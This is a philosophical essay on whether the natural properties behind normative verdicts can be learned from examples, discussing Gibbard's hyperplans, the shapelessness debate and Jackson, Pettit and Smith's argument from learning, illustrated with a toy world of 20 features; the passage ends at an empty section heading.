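# The Learnability of Gerrymandered Natural Properties Behind Normative Verdicts

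## What is a hyperplan, and which natural property does it fix?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they judge an act right, wrong or permissible, and what could make such judgements correct. One of its long-running questions is how normative judgements relate to ordinary facts, such as who got hurt or who had promised what to whom. Most philosophers accept that two acts alike in every factual respect cannot differ in whether they are okay to do. If so, and if we are generous about what counts as a property, then all the acts that a consistent person would judge okay share some factual property. But it may be impossible to learn that property from examples. It might be as simple as causing no pain, or it might be an endless list of particular acts in particular circumstances, with nothing connecting the entries. In that case, seeing a thousand entries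 would not help a learner identify another.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued for the shared property in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). Gibbard is an expressivist, which means he explains a normative word by starting from the state of mind that a speaker expresses in using it, whereas one might explain "water" by starting from what the word stands for in the world. In this book the state of mind is a plan. If Holmes thinks that packing is the thing to do, he has settled on packing. Gibbard calls such concepts plan-laden, because whoever uses one expresses a plan and not only a belief about the facts. "Okay to do" is also plan-laden. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, paraphrases Gibbard as saying that to judge an act okay is to rule out ruling it out. In this report, a verdict is a judgement that an act is or is not okay to do in a given circumstance.

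### Plans without gaps

A hyperplan is an idealised plan with no gaps or inconsistencies. Ordinary plans settle a few choices, such as which train to catch tomorrow, and leave most open. A hyperplan "covers any occasion for choice one might conceivably be in", in Gibbard's words, and it permits or forbids every alternative open on that occasion. Yalcin (2022) sets out the formal version in *Modeling with Hyperplans*. A situation *s* consists of a possible world, an agent in that world and a time at which the agent has a choice to make. Each situation has a set *a*(*s*) of alternatives, which are acts specified in full detail. A hyperplan *p* is a function that assigns to each situation a non-empty subset *p*(*s*) of those alternatives, which are the permitted ones.

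A hyperplan settles what is okay for every possible agent, not just for one person. Gibbard can make sense of this because he lets people plan hypothetically for being in someone else's position. There is an actual world but, as Yalcin puts it, no "actual hyperplan", because the facts do not single out one hyperplan as correct.

Gibbard has since come to doubt the word "plan", though not the structure. A traveller who finds two trains equally good regards both as okay, but in everyday speech she plans to take only the one she picks. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard therefore prefers to speak of what a person permits, requires or forbids herself. He also accepts Yalcin's suggestion that the input to a hyperplan might as well be the agent's subjective predicament, meaning the range of situations compatible with her beliefs. On that version, whether an act is okay depends on what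 the agent believes about her situation, which is still a matter of fact about her.

### From plans to a shared property

Supervenience is the idea that normative differences require factual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched this one in how much he took and how, the trust his customers placed in him, what he did with the money and everything that came of it. Weak supervenience requires the link between facts and verdicts to hold only within each possible world taken separately, so rightness could go with happiness in one world and with virtue in another. Strong supervenience requires the same link to hold across all worlds. Gibbard needs the strong form, and a hyperplan provides it because a single hyperplan covers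 the situations of every world.

Gibbard's argument starts from what a plan must be like for anyone to follow it. Its key premise, quoted in Atiq's *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, is that "a plan can distinguish between situations only in terms of their prosaically factual properties". By "prosaically factual" Gibbard means, roughly, what observation or an empirical science could in principle detect. He would include even the properties of ghosts and gods, so long as someone could recognise them. The reason for the premise is that a planner couldn't follow an instruction to lie in one situation and tell the truth in another if nothing recognisable separated the two.

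Gibbard's example of someone with a hyperplan is the goddess Hera, and *Is Gibbard a Realist?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2005) uses her to work through the argument. Hera has a view about every choice that anybody could face. By the premise, she never permits an act in one case and forbids it in another that matches it in every factual respect. So if she permits an act, she permits every act that fits the same complete factual description. The acts she permits are therefore exactly those that fit at least one of the complete descriptions of permitted acts. Fitting one of these descriptions is a natural property that all and only the permitted acts share. "Natural" here means only that ordinary non-normative facts fix the property, however complicated its description. We can call this property the verdict property of her hyperplan.

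Joe, an ordinary planner, has made up his mind about very few of the situations that Hera has settled. He could fill in the gaps in many ways without going back on anything, and each resulting hyperplan has a verdict property. Gibbard concludes that Joe is already committed to there being such a property. This leaves open which property it is, because different ways of filling in Joe's plans yield different ones. Schroeder (2022), in *Convergence in Plan*, compares the status of the claim that there is such a property, on Gibbard's view, with that of a truth of logic, in that every rational thinker ought to accept it, whatever else he thinks about how to live.

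Critics have challenged both the beginning and the end of this argument. Atiq disputes the opening premise. A person can want to treat Fred better than Bob simply because he is Fred, even if the two are alike in every quality that different people could share. The wish may be whimsical or unfair, but it is intelligible, and an expressivist who builds normative judgements out of motivations seems to have to accept a matching judgement. Atiq concludes that expressivists should defend supervenience as an ordinary normative truth and give up the claim that it follows from the concepts alone. The issue also matters for learnability, which requires that the relevant properties can recur. If a hyperplan depended on a property that only one situation could ever have, no number of examples would help a learner judge a new case.

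In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton worries about the step from Hera to Joe, which relies on the principle that a person is committed to whatever he would accept in every complete state of mind he could reach without changing his mind. Morton points out that he has no belief about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and that he believes he has none. If he adds beliefs until the set is complete and never drops any, he ends up with an opinion about the next prime minister and the belief that he has no such opinion, a combination no sane agent has. One can patch the construction to avoid this, but Morton argues that some of the patched states would still contain false beliefs about themselves, including the belief that some okay act lacks the property that all okay acts in fact share.

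This is a real problem for the claim about what Joe ought to accept. It is much less of a problem for the claim about Hera, since Morton grants that, seen from outside, a complete set of verdicts determines a class of acts. Learnability concerns that class, which can still be learnable even if Gibbard's last step fails.

### The long "or"

Majors's reconstruction makes the shape of the property plain. In situation S1 the planner settles on an act with property P1, in S2 on an act with property P2, and so on through every possible situation. One can then form a disjunction, an "or" statement, out of all these properties:

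P* = P1 or P2 or P3 or …

An act has P* if it satisfies at least one of the disjuncts, the alternatives joined by "or". The hyperplan is in effect to do something that has P* in every situation. (Majors works with "the thing to do"; for "okay to do", the disjuncts include every permitted act in each situation.) Each disjunct has to specify the circumstances of the act. Giving back a borrowed knife may be okay when the owner is calm but not when he is in a rage, so the disjunct is "returning the knife to a calm owner". "Returning the knife" would also cover returning it to an owner in a rage.

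Gibbard's premise about plans guarantees that a person could recognise each disjunct. But a planner in S2 needs to recognise only P2, and nobody has to grasp the whole list. Majors warns against the fallacy of composition, the mistake of supposing that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. He uses the warning to deny that P* is a natural kind, which is a separate dispute, but it also applies to recognition. Someone could be able to identify P1, P2 and every other disjunct when told to look for it, and still have no way of telling whether a case nobody had told her about belonged on the list. With infinitely many situations, the list has no end, and the Schroeters accordingly describe the property as perhaps complicated, "or even infinitely disjunctive".

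P* counts as a property on Gibbard's permissive view, on which joining any two properties with "and" or "or", or putting "not" in front of one, always gives another. If being a cat and being a teapot are properties, then so is being a cat or a teapot. Other philosophers reserve the word for respects in which things really resemble one another, and would want to see such a resemblance before granting that P* exists. The permissive view requires only that factual descriptions mark out the members of a class of acts for that class to have its own property, so it takes little to show that a verdict property exists.

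Gibbard says that this property *constitutes* being okay to do, in the way that being H2O constitutes being water. The Schroeters spell out the comparison as two conditions, that the properties coincide in every possible case and that something is water because it is H2O. The concepts remain distinct. People used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and a person can likewise know what "okay to do" means without knowing which natural property she is committed to. Finding that out takes normative argument about how to live, just as finding out what water is took chemistry.

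The comparison suits Gibbard's purpose, but it can mislead about learning. Chemists could generalize from a few samples of water because all samples share a structure. Neither condition on constitution requires instances of the verdict property to share anything similar. Gibbard's illustrations can mislead in a similar way. Hera, for example, plans for every agent in every situation to do whatever gives that agent the most pleasure. This hyperplan fits in a sentence, but the argument does not require hyperplans to be that simple.

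### Green, grue and the next case

A property is projectible if finding it in examined cases gives one reason to expect it in unexamined ones. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives the standard example of a property that is not projectible. A thing is *grue* if either someone examines it before some fixed future date and it is green, or nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we only count favourable cases, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally well supported. Yet the two generalisations conflict about emeralds first examined after the date, and everyone trusts the prediction that those emeralds will be green.

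Goodman proposed that the trouble with grue is that it has no history of use in past predictions, while green has a long one. Grue's definition is exact and involves only plain facts, and its two disjuncts are easy to recognise. The definition does mention a date, but Goodman replied that this depends on which words are taken as basic. If we define *bleen* as the reverse of grue (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) and take grue and bleen as the basic words, then the definition of "green" has to mention a date.

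A gerrymandered property groups things by a list or an artificial boundary, without any evident similarity among them. Grue is a mild case because it has only two disjuncts. A verdict property could have any number of disjuncts, and nothing said so far rules out each being as arbitrary as grue's cut-off date.

### Two hyperplans in a toy world

The difference between having a verdict property and having a learnable one is easiest to see in a world small enough that we can count its possible circumstances. Suppose that 20 yes/no features describe every circumstance completely. One feature is whether the available act would cause pain. Others might be whether it would break a promise, whether anyone is watching and whether it is raining. In each circumstance the agent can do the act or refrain, and refraining is always okay, so every hyperplan leaves her a permitted option. There are 2²⁰, or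 1,048,576, possible circumstances, and a hyperplan for this world is a list of verdicts on the act, one for each circumstance.

The no-pain plan permits the act whenever it would cause no pain and forbids it otherwise. The coin-toss plan is an arbitrary list, made by tossing a fair coin once for every circumstance and recording the results. It permits the act wherever the coin landed heads. Once the list is complete, nothing about it is random, and anyone who has it can look up any circumstance and follow the plan exactly.

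Both plans satisfy everything that Gibbard asks for. Each distinguishes circumstances only by recognisable facts, and neither gives different verdicts on circumstances that match in all 20 features, because each complete description has a single entry. For either plan, one can list the permitted cases and join them with "or". The no-pain plan gives 524,288 disjuncts, each specifying yes or no for all 20 features. The coin-toss plan gives roughly as many, so at this stage the two disjunctions look alike.

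The no-pain plan can be shortened far more than the coin-toss plan. The disjuncts of the no-pain plan can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether it is raining. "No pain, and so on, and raining" or "no pain, and so on, and dry" is equivalent to "no pain, and so on", so each pair merges into one line and 262,144 lines remain. Merging over the other 18 irrelevant features in the same way leaves the single line "the act causes no pain". Nearly every line of the coin-toss plan can also merge with another, because about ten of the 20 circumstances that differ from it in a single feature are permitted too. But the merged blocks rarely cover more than 16 circumstances, so at least tens of thousands of lines remain. Storing one bit per circumstance records the coin-toss plan in 128 kilobytes, and for almost any sequence of tosses no other method does appreciably better.

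A learner who sees 1,000 verdicts from the no-pain plan can notice that the permitted acts are always the painless ones and use this to predict the next verdict. But 1,000 verdicts from the coin-toss plan give the learner no information about the other 1,047,576. Learning theory can quantify how many examples each plan requires. Even the no-pain plan has grue-like rivals. One hyperplan permits painless acts in the 1,000 circumstances the learner has seen and painful acts everywhere else, so it agrees with the no-pain plan on every example so far. To generalise correctly, the learner must therefore already prefer some of the hyperplans that fit the examples over others.

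Gibbard's premises hold of both plans, but only one of the plans has a property that a learner could extend from a sample. The premises therefore imply neither that verdict properties are learnable nor that they are unlearnable. Nearly all of the toy world's 2^1,048,576 hyperplans resemble the coin-toss plan far more than the no-pain plan, but this is weak evidence about the plans that people have, because nobody picks a plan at random from all the consistent ones.

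There is also no single verdict property to investigate. The Schroeters imagine two planners, each with only one basic aim in every possible circumstance. Andy's is to maximise hand-clasping, and Greta's is to count blades of grass. Both are consistent and meet the conditions of Gibbard's argument, but the acts that Andy permits share one natural property and the acts that Greta permits share another. The Schroeters take this to show that Gibbard is not a realist, because realists hold that all competent speakers pick out the same property with "the right thing to do", and his theory doesn't guarantee this. Gibbard treats the identity of that property as a normative question, which Andy and Greta would each answer from within their own plans. We can study learnability without settling this dispute. Andy's property and Greta's are both easy to describe, and a few of Andy's verdicts would help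 an observer predict his others, but not Greta's. A sample that mixed their verdicts without saying whose they were could make two very simple properties look like one disorderly property. The question of whether a verdict property can be learned therefore has to be about a particular planner, or a group whose plans largely agree.

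## Could right actions have nothing descriptive in common?

Several philosophers suspect that actual moral judgement partly resembles the coin-toss plan. On their view, kind acts share kindness and right acts share rightness, but nobody could state what else either group has in common without using evaluative words. Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness". Discussion of it goes back to a passage in John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981).

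### What supervenience leaves open

McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who in his view both held that people project value onto a world that contains none. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell thought this committed them to splitting every value judgement into a sensitivity to some value-free feature of the world and a tendency to take an attitude towards things that have it. If value judgements worked like that, every evaluative classification would have a matching value-free one. An outsider who did not share the attitude could then learn where insiders apply a word such as "kind" just by learning to detect the relevant feature.

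Supervenience does not guarantee a matching factual classification. It requires a factual difference between any two acts that get different verdicts, but that difference may vary from pair to pair, so there need be no single factual respect that separates all the kind acts from all the unkind ones. McDowell concludes that however long a list of kind acts we draw up in factual terms, those terms may offer no way of grouping just those acts together. He takes it to follow, in a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), that there need be no factual term for the class that anyone could master "in a way that would enable one to go on to new cases".

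The coin-toss plan supports McDowell's point, since the features that separate a permitted case from a forbidden one vary unsystematically from pair to pair. In morality, however, McDowell thinks that insiders do see something that unites the cases, though they could not see it without sharing the evaluative outlook. A planner with that outlook could easily extend her verdicts to new cases, while somebody working from factual descriptions of her past verdicts could not extend them at all.

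### Meanings, extensions and properties

Väyrynen points out that "shapeless" can express several claims. One is only that no factual classification is built into the meaning of a moral term like "good". Almost anyone can accept this, even a hedonist who believes that all and only pleasant things are good, as long as he regards his hedonism as a discovery and not as a definition. Blackburn accepts it too. In a passage Väyrynen quotes, he says that telling which moral quality goes with a natural state means moralising, and that people who moralise badly need not be confused about what their words mean.

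A stronger claim is that no factual similarity unites the extension of a moral term, meaning all the actual and possible things to which it correctly applies. This rules out even similarities that no one could find by reflecting on meanings. Hedonists must reject this, since they think pleasantness unites those things. Väyrynen thinks philosophers need this claim if shapelessness is to support the conclusions they want to draw from it. He also mentions a purely metaphysical version about the property of goodness itself, which would make sense even if no word or concept picked out that property.

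The reading about extensions is the one that matters for a learner, who receives factual descriptions of acts, each with a verdict attached, and tries to find out which further acts would get the same verdict. She can succeed with a hedonist's verdicts even though the meaning of "okay" doesn't involve pleasure. The version about properties adds little, because on Gibbard's permissive view any class of permitted acts has its own property. However, Väyrynen's extensions contain what a term *correctly* applies to, whereas the learner wants to know what a particular planner permits, rightly or wrongly, and Andy's plan to maximise hand-clasping would not be shapeless even if the true morality were.

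A class can have a shape even if no learner will ever be able to learn it. Väyrynen treats shapelessness as a claim about what is possible in principle, and notes that a class would not be shapeless just because its pattern was too complex for anyone to capture in language or thought.

### Blackburn's reply, and two later defences

*Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin 2017) connects Blackburn's 1981 reply to McDowell with the point that a factual pattern may exist even if we can describe it only poorly. People can recognise a friend's walk from across the street without being able to say what is distinctive about it. So our failure to state what kind acts have in common is weak evidence that they have nothing in common. This should encourage anyone interested in learning, because a learner needs to follow the pattern but does not have to state it.

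Roberts reports a different reply that Blackburn made in 1992. Blackburn imagines people who use the word "fat" with a sneer but spare Pavarotti, because they admire him too much in other ways. Everyone they sneer at is fat, but their attitude helps decide who is in the class, so an outsider who could detect only fatness would make mistakes. Blackburn concludes that someone who explains moral language by attitudes can agree with McDowell about the outsider. Roberts adds that this works only if nobody can reduce the exceptions to a manageable set of rules. Otherwise one could add the rules to "fat" and get a factual term for exactly the same people. The reply may rescue Blackburn's theory, but it leaves a learner without a neat factual boundary. She might still predict the exceptions quite well if her inputs included whom the sneerers admire, which is itself a psychological fact.

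Kirchin defends a version of shapelessness with an example about chocolate. It might be cruel not to share chocolate with a small child who desperately wants some, but it can be kind to refuse if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share despite that risk. It might even be kind to give her an extra piece when fairness to others counts against it, provided that nothing else will stop the tears and no bad habit will form. If new features can go on reversing the verdict indefinitely, kindness "outruns" any factual characterisation of it. Kirchin imagines an outsider who follows a friendly insider, notes the factual features of everything the insider calls kind, and must judge new cases from the notes alone; the outsider could judge them all correctly, but only by luck.

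Kirchin notes that the argument requires infinitely many ways of being kind, not just infinitely many kind acts, because a patient person could list any finite number of ways, even 20,005. He finds no support for that assumption except examples like the chocolate one, which persuade only people who already expect the reversals never to stop. He therefore rejects the usual argument as question-begging, whether it concludes that the evaluative *is* shapeless or only that it probably is.

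Reversals do not require a long rule. Suppose that ten of the toy world's 20 features count for an act and ten against, and the plan is to permit the act when more of the features present count for it than against it. A storyteller could reverse the verdict 20 times by adding considerations one at a time, alternately for and against. Written as an "or" statement and simplified as far as possible, the plan still needs 167,960 lines, each naming the state of 11 features. Yet it can be described in one sentence, and the permitted acts do have something in common, namely a favourable balance. The considerations in the chocolate case (the child's teeth, her feelings, fairness, her habits) look very much like things a short weighing rule would weigh.

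Roberts would object that such a rule assumes that each consideration always counts on the same side. In her example, slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying in it and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. On the view she sets out, only evaluation can determine, case by case, which features make an act tactful. She allows that we may be able to say roughly what tactful acts are like (they have something to do with concern for other people's feelings) without being able to say exactly. A weighing rule can accommodate some of this by scoring combinations of features instead of single ones. This makes the rule longer, but we can't tell from the tact example how much longer.

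Roberts also argues that shapelessness would widen the range of facts on which a verdict can depend. Two acts might share all their own factual features and yet differ in tact because of their context, and she thinks only the facts of the entire world would be certain to settle whether an act is tactful. That would be very bad for learning, since no two examples would ever match in everything relevant. But shapelessness alone does not imply that verdicts depend on so much. The coin-toss plan is as shapeless as a plan can be, yet its verdicts depend on only 20 features. The threat to learning comes from the further idea that any fact might alter the relevance of any other.

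Roberts grants that there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness. Kirchin concludes that the evaluative *could be* shapeless, and that even if we had found a complete factual pattern, we could never know that we had. He thinks people's confidence in applying words like "kind" would be odd if they were guided by a factual pattern they could never be sure of having. This point concerns how we should understand our own state of mind, and Kirchin doesn't regard it as decisive. It has little force against learnability, because a learner who has the right rule will judge new cases correctly whether or not she can prove that the rule is complete.

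### Majors's constraint on natural kinds

Majors has a more direct argument against Gibbard's disjunction. He proposes a constraint on kinds in two forms, which he considers equivalent once the relevant sciences are complete. The first is that if a property belongs to a certain level, such as physics or psychology, it must be possible to pick it out with that level's descriptive and explanatory resources. The second is that the things that have the property must share something discernible at that level. Electrons meet the constraint because they all have a certain mass and charge, and physics can describe both. Beliefs meet it as a psychological kind. Majors knows of no clear case of a kind that fails, and he doubts that it would make sense to call something a physical kind if one could not refer to it in the language of physics.

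Majors then applies the constraint to the long disjunction. For his purposes, the natural level includes everything except the ethical or evaluative. Writing the disjunction down requires knowing which factual conditions make an act good, and that is moral knowledge. According to Majors, the disjuncts have in common only that each suffices for goodness, and this can't be recognized from the natural level. He considers a suggestion, taken from Ned Block's work on mental terms, that we could add the whole disjunction to our factual vocabulary. He answers that we could make any property natural this way, so the claim that goodness is natural would become trivial.

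Majors's claim that the list requires moral knowledge has some force as an objection to calling the property a natural kind, but it is much weaker as evidence about learning, because it confuses how somebody compiled a list with what is on it. Suppose that an observer records, one at a time, the acts that Hera's pleasure-maximising plan permits. The observer has to consult Hera's verdicts to make each entry, but the entries still share something that psychology can describe, and the observer may come to notice it. A learner who works from examples is in the same position. Her teacher's verdicts supply the moral knowledge, and she still has to find something in the entries that carries over to unlabelled cases. Majors asserts that there is no such common factor, but the need for moral knowledge in writing the list does not show that he is right.

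### Jade

Majors compares goodness with mental states. He says that all the possible physical bases of a given mental state may have nothing physical in common, in which case they do not form a physical kind, even though the mental state is a psychological kind. Jaegwon Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) explores what this would mean for generalising from samples. Kim's example is jade, a word that covers two similar-looking minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined many pieces of jade, found them all green, and concluded that jade is green. If we then discover that every piece was jadeite, we should no longer think the generalisation is well supported, because green jadeite is no reason to expect green nephrite. Kim was mainly concerned with pain. If pain is one physical state in humans and another in creatures built differently, studying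 the human state may reveal nothing about theirs.

The lesson applies only partly to verdicts, because Kim's geologist already knows which stones are jade and wants to learn something further about them, whereas a learner of verdicts wants to know which acts belong to the class. Learning which stones are jade is not especially hard. Someone who has handled labelled pieces of both minerals, along with some stones that are neither, can sort new stones well, even though the stones she calls jade share no mineral structure. A class can therefore lack a unifying similarity and still be easy to learn, provided that it consists of a few kinds and the examples include all of them.

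How well someone can learn a planner's verdicts from examples depends heavily on how many kinds of act the planner permits. Suppose that these kinds are equally common, that examples of one kind provide no information about any other, and that the learner sees 1,000 permitted acts chosen at random. If there are two kinds, she will almost certainly have seen both. If there are 1,000 kinds, the chance that the next permitted act is of a kind she hasn't seen is about 37 per cent. With a million kinds, it is 99.9 per cent. Some moral examples may well be related as jadeite is to nephrite, so that verdicts about promises between friends are no guide to how a doctor should divide scarce medicine. But Kim's example doesn't show whether a planner's verdicts divide in this way, or into how many kinds.

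### Is there anything special about moral terms?

Väyrynen can find no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claims only to remove the prejudice that supervenience rules shapelessness out. He also draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, but Väyrynen thinks this supports at most the claim about meanings. Nor does shapelessness follow from the view that goodness is not a natural property. Someone who holds that view can still say that all and only good things increase utility, as long as they don't identify goodness with increasing utility. Good things would then have a factual shape. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone expressly advocate, in an earlier paper by Kirchin, is that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know. Väyrynen agrees, but adds that for all he knows the shapelessness claim is false.

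Väyrynen's other point is that a great many non-evaluative terms seem to be shapeless in the same sense. One of his examples is "painful". Burns, migraines, kidney stones and electric shocks are all painful, but it is hard to say what they have in common without using "painful" or a synonym. The common feature is not tissue damage, because a migraine need not involve any and some injuries do not hurt. Pressure, heat and inflammation each cover only some of the cases. An outsider who had only a list of such physical conditions could easily go wrong about the next one. Descriptions that avoid the word "painful" therefore fail to capture what it applies to, as is supposed to happen with "kind", yet Väyrynen holds that "painful" is not an evaluative term. For readers who suspect that "painful" reflects some special human interest, he adds a case from biology. Knocking out a gene may make no difference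 to how a bodily structure develops, because other genes do the same job, while removing a few cells may disrupt it badly. The terms biologists use for such structures may therefore pick out nothing unified at the level of genes or molecules.

Väyrynen concludes that outrunning shows at most that we cannot capture a term using vocabulary that excludes it. This may be true of "morally good", but it would not be specific to morality.

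The pain example also bears on the no-pain plan, which fits on a single line only because the toy world has a feature for pain. If we replace that feature with facts about nerves and tissue, the plan permits exactly the same acts, but its description may become a very long list joined by "or". Whether a class has a usable shape depends on the vocabulary in which the learner receives her examples. McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, make a similar point about tin openers. These are physical objects, but physical terms give no reason to group them together, whereas anyone who can mention purposes can do so easily. The choice of vocabulary is therefore crucial for a learner, but Kirchin remarks that participants in the debate seldom say whether the factual descriptions they have in mind concern intentions, movements of limbs or sub-atomic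 structures.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. For the no-pain plan, adding a single non-evaluative word restores the short description. For a real planner's verdicts, only the word "okay" might do so, and including it among the features would give the learner the answer.

Väyrynen gives reasons to expect that many evaluative terms have a factual shape once the context is held fixed. Old redwoods and old bumblebees do not share an age, so a learner who saw both labelled "old" without being told what kind of thing each was would find the label baffling. Within either group, a simple age threshold explains the label. He treats "selfish" in the same way. If the context settles that it is selfish to prefer some happiness for oneself over ten units more for other people, then everything selfish in that context meets or exceeds that threshold, and a person could grasp the threshold without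 having the concept of selfishness. Moral goodness depends on several qualities, but if a context fixes which ones matter and how much, Väyrynen sees no reason why the good things in that context should not be unified too. He acknowledges that this depends on the hard and unsettled question of how contexts fix extensions. A learner would also have to find out which context she was in.

McDowell therefore shows that the acts a person judges okay could have nothing factual in common, but neither he nor his defenders give evidence that this is true of any actual person. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that such acts must have something factual in common, because people learn moral terms from a limited number of examples.

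## Does our ability to learn moral terms show that there is a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with a verdict that changes as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge the act right. When we learn that many more lives were lost as a result, we return to our first verdict. Presumably nobody taught us what to say about that exact combination of facts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that people could not judge new cases like this unless right acts had something factual in common.

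Jackson, Pettit and Smith are arguing against moral particularists. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, separate two claims that particularists tend to make together. The first is that no finite, exceptionless principle specifies the factual conditions under which a moral verdict is justified. The second is that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against an act in another. The fact that I would enjoy something is usually a reason to do it, but a sadist's enjoyment counts against what he does. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reject the first claim and are prepared to accept the second. These positions are compatible because a short rule can let one feature count in favour of an act when a second feature is present and against it otherwise.

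### From a few cases to new ones

The argument from learning has five steps, which López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, sets out with long quotations from the original:

1. The word "right" marks a division between acts, and to understand it is to grasp that division.
2. People are finite, so they learn the word from a finite number of cases.
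3. They can then apply it to cases they have never met.
4. They could not do this if the right acts were a random collection, or if the collection looked random as far as anyone could tell.
5. So the right acts have something in common that people can pick up from a sample.

The toy world of 20 features shows why the fourth step is plausible. A learner of the coin-toss plan can only guess new verdicts, and her chance of guessing the next 20 correctly is one in 1,048,576. If she gets them all right, we should conclude that she has not been learning from a coin-toss plan.

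How much the fifth step establishes depends on what "in common" means, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith use the phrase in a very weak sense. They count as a commonality whatever "enables projection" from some cases to others, even if it is enormously complex or a disjunction. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of games, which seem to share no single feature. Suppose that games G1 and G2 share feature F1, G2 and G3 share F2, and G3 and G4 share F3. None of these features belongs to all four games, but each game has F1 or F2 or F3.

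The four games also share the property of being G1, G2, G3 or G4, so finding a commonality in this way may seem too easy. Tsu accepts that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have in mind the more interesting kind of disjunction, "F1 or F2 or F3". The difference matters to a learner because that disjunction would cover a newly invented fifth game that had F2, whereas the list of four games would not. Gibbard's argument guarantees only a list. As McNaughton and Rawling note, Jackson had acknowledged in 1998 that moral properties could be identical with descriptive ones even if no pattern connected the instances, and the argument from learning is meant to show that a pattern does connect them.

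The argument must still show that the pattern is factual. Someone could accept all five steps and say that right acts share only their rightness, which people learn to recognise. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that this is G. E. Moore's century-old view that moral properties are in a class of their own, and they accuse particularists who hold it of "false advertising". That complaint is about the view's novelty and doesn't show that the view is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a better reason to reject it when stating the case against particularism. An act is wrong because of its non-moral features, and people detect those features in ordinary ways. Unless their ability is inexplicable, good judges must have at least implicit knowledge of which non-moral features go with which verdicts.

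The ability to use a moral word also doesn't show that its users have found a pattern in the acts to which it correctly applies. A butcher and a vegetarian both understand "wrong", but they disagree about which acts are wrong. If understanding the word required grasping which acts are wrong, at least one of them would not understand it. On Gibbard's theory, people who learn "okay to do" learn how to express what they permit, and Andy the hand-clasper and Greta the grass-counter could both learn that.

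We can repair the argument by applying it to a planner instead of a word. We then have to explain why other people can often predict her verdicts on cases they have never discussed with her. If her friends have heard only some of her verdicts and can foresee many of the others, her verdicts must follow some pattern that her friends have picked up. The fact that she always has a verdict would not show this, since she would also have one if she secretly tossed a coin each time. This version doesn't assume that she judges correctly, but its conclusion applies only to her, and only to the extent that people can predict her.

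### Should similar acts get the same verdict?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a separate argument that they regard as decisive. It rests on what they call the platitude that predicates apply because of how things are. Tsu divides this into two demands. The same moral word should apply to two acts that are similar in natural respects unless there is a good reason why not, and it should not apply to two dissimilar acts unless there is a good reason why it does. Much moral argument takes this form. People who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who object to contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts had no pattern at the natural level, it would be incredible that we apply "right" so consistently to them and to nothing else.

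The slogan alone adds nothing to supervenience, which even the coin-toss plan satisfies. The demand that similar cases get similar verdicts is stronger. If we change a single feature of a circumstance, such as whether it is raining, the coin-toss verdict reverses about half the time, and a follower of the plan could give no reason except that the new verdict is the one on the list. Under the no-pain plan, only one of the 20 possible changes reverses the verdict.

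But a plan can fail this demand and still have a pattern. Suppose a planner permits the act exactly when an even number of the 20 features are present. Changing any one feature reverses her verdict, although her plan fits in one sentence. The habit of comparing similar cases is evidence about what human plans are like, and it does not follow just from the idea that verdicts depend on facts.

Tsu responds that people can apply a word consistently to very different things. We could follow the rule for "grue", and we do call both jadeite and nephrite "jade". His examples show that consistent use does not require a natural resemblance, but it may still require a pattern, since "grue" and "jade" each have a rule with only two clauses.

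He is more persuasive when he says that the platitude is empty without a measure of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are alike on some measures and unlike on others, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not say which measure they mean. Every learner needs such a measure to pick which old cases to consult about a new one. The same acts may look orderly to one learner and chaotic to another who weighs their features differently.

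### Why has nobody stated the pattern?

Tsu also raises four challenges to the argument from learning. One comes from the philosopher Jay Garfield. Human minds are limited, so any pattern that people can learn should be short and clear, and somebody should have been able to state it. Yet hardly anyone has even tried to state what unites all games, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not. They might say that people can grasp a pattern without being able to state it. Tsu replies that they would then have to explain how people grasp something so complex.

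Language offers a partial answer, since it shows that people can learn patterns they cannot state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that a person may just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar. Children acquire this ability from a finite amount of speech, though linguists still disagree about the rules. This doesn't explain how children do it.

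Garfield is right that a finite learner can store only a finite amount, but a brain can store far more than anyone could put into a definition. A pattern can also look longer than it is when we lack a word needed to state it briefly. Someone with no way of expressing "more" might follow by feel the plan of weighing ten favourable features against ten unfavourable ones, yet think it could never be written down.

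The lack of an agreed formula is still evidence against very simple patterns. If people's verdicts depended only on whether an act caused pain, someone would have noticed by now, and Kirchin's outsider would soon have completed their notes. Garfield's challenge therefore makes a one-line rule unlikely, but gives little reason to think that there is no rule at all.

### Prototypes and defaults

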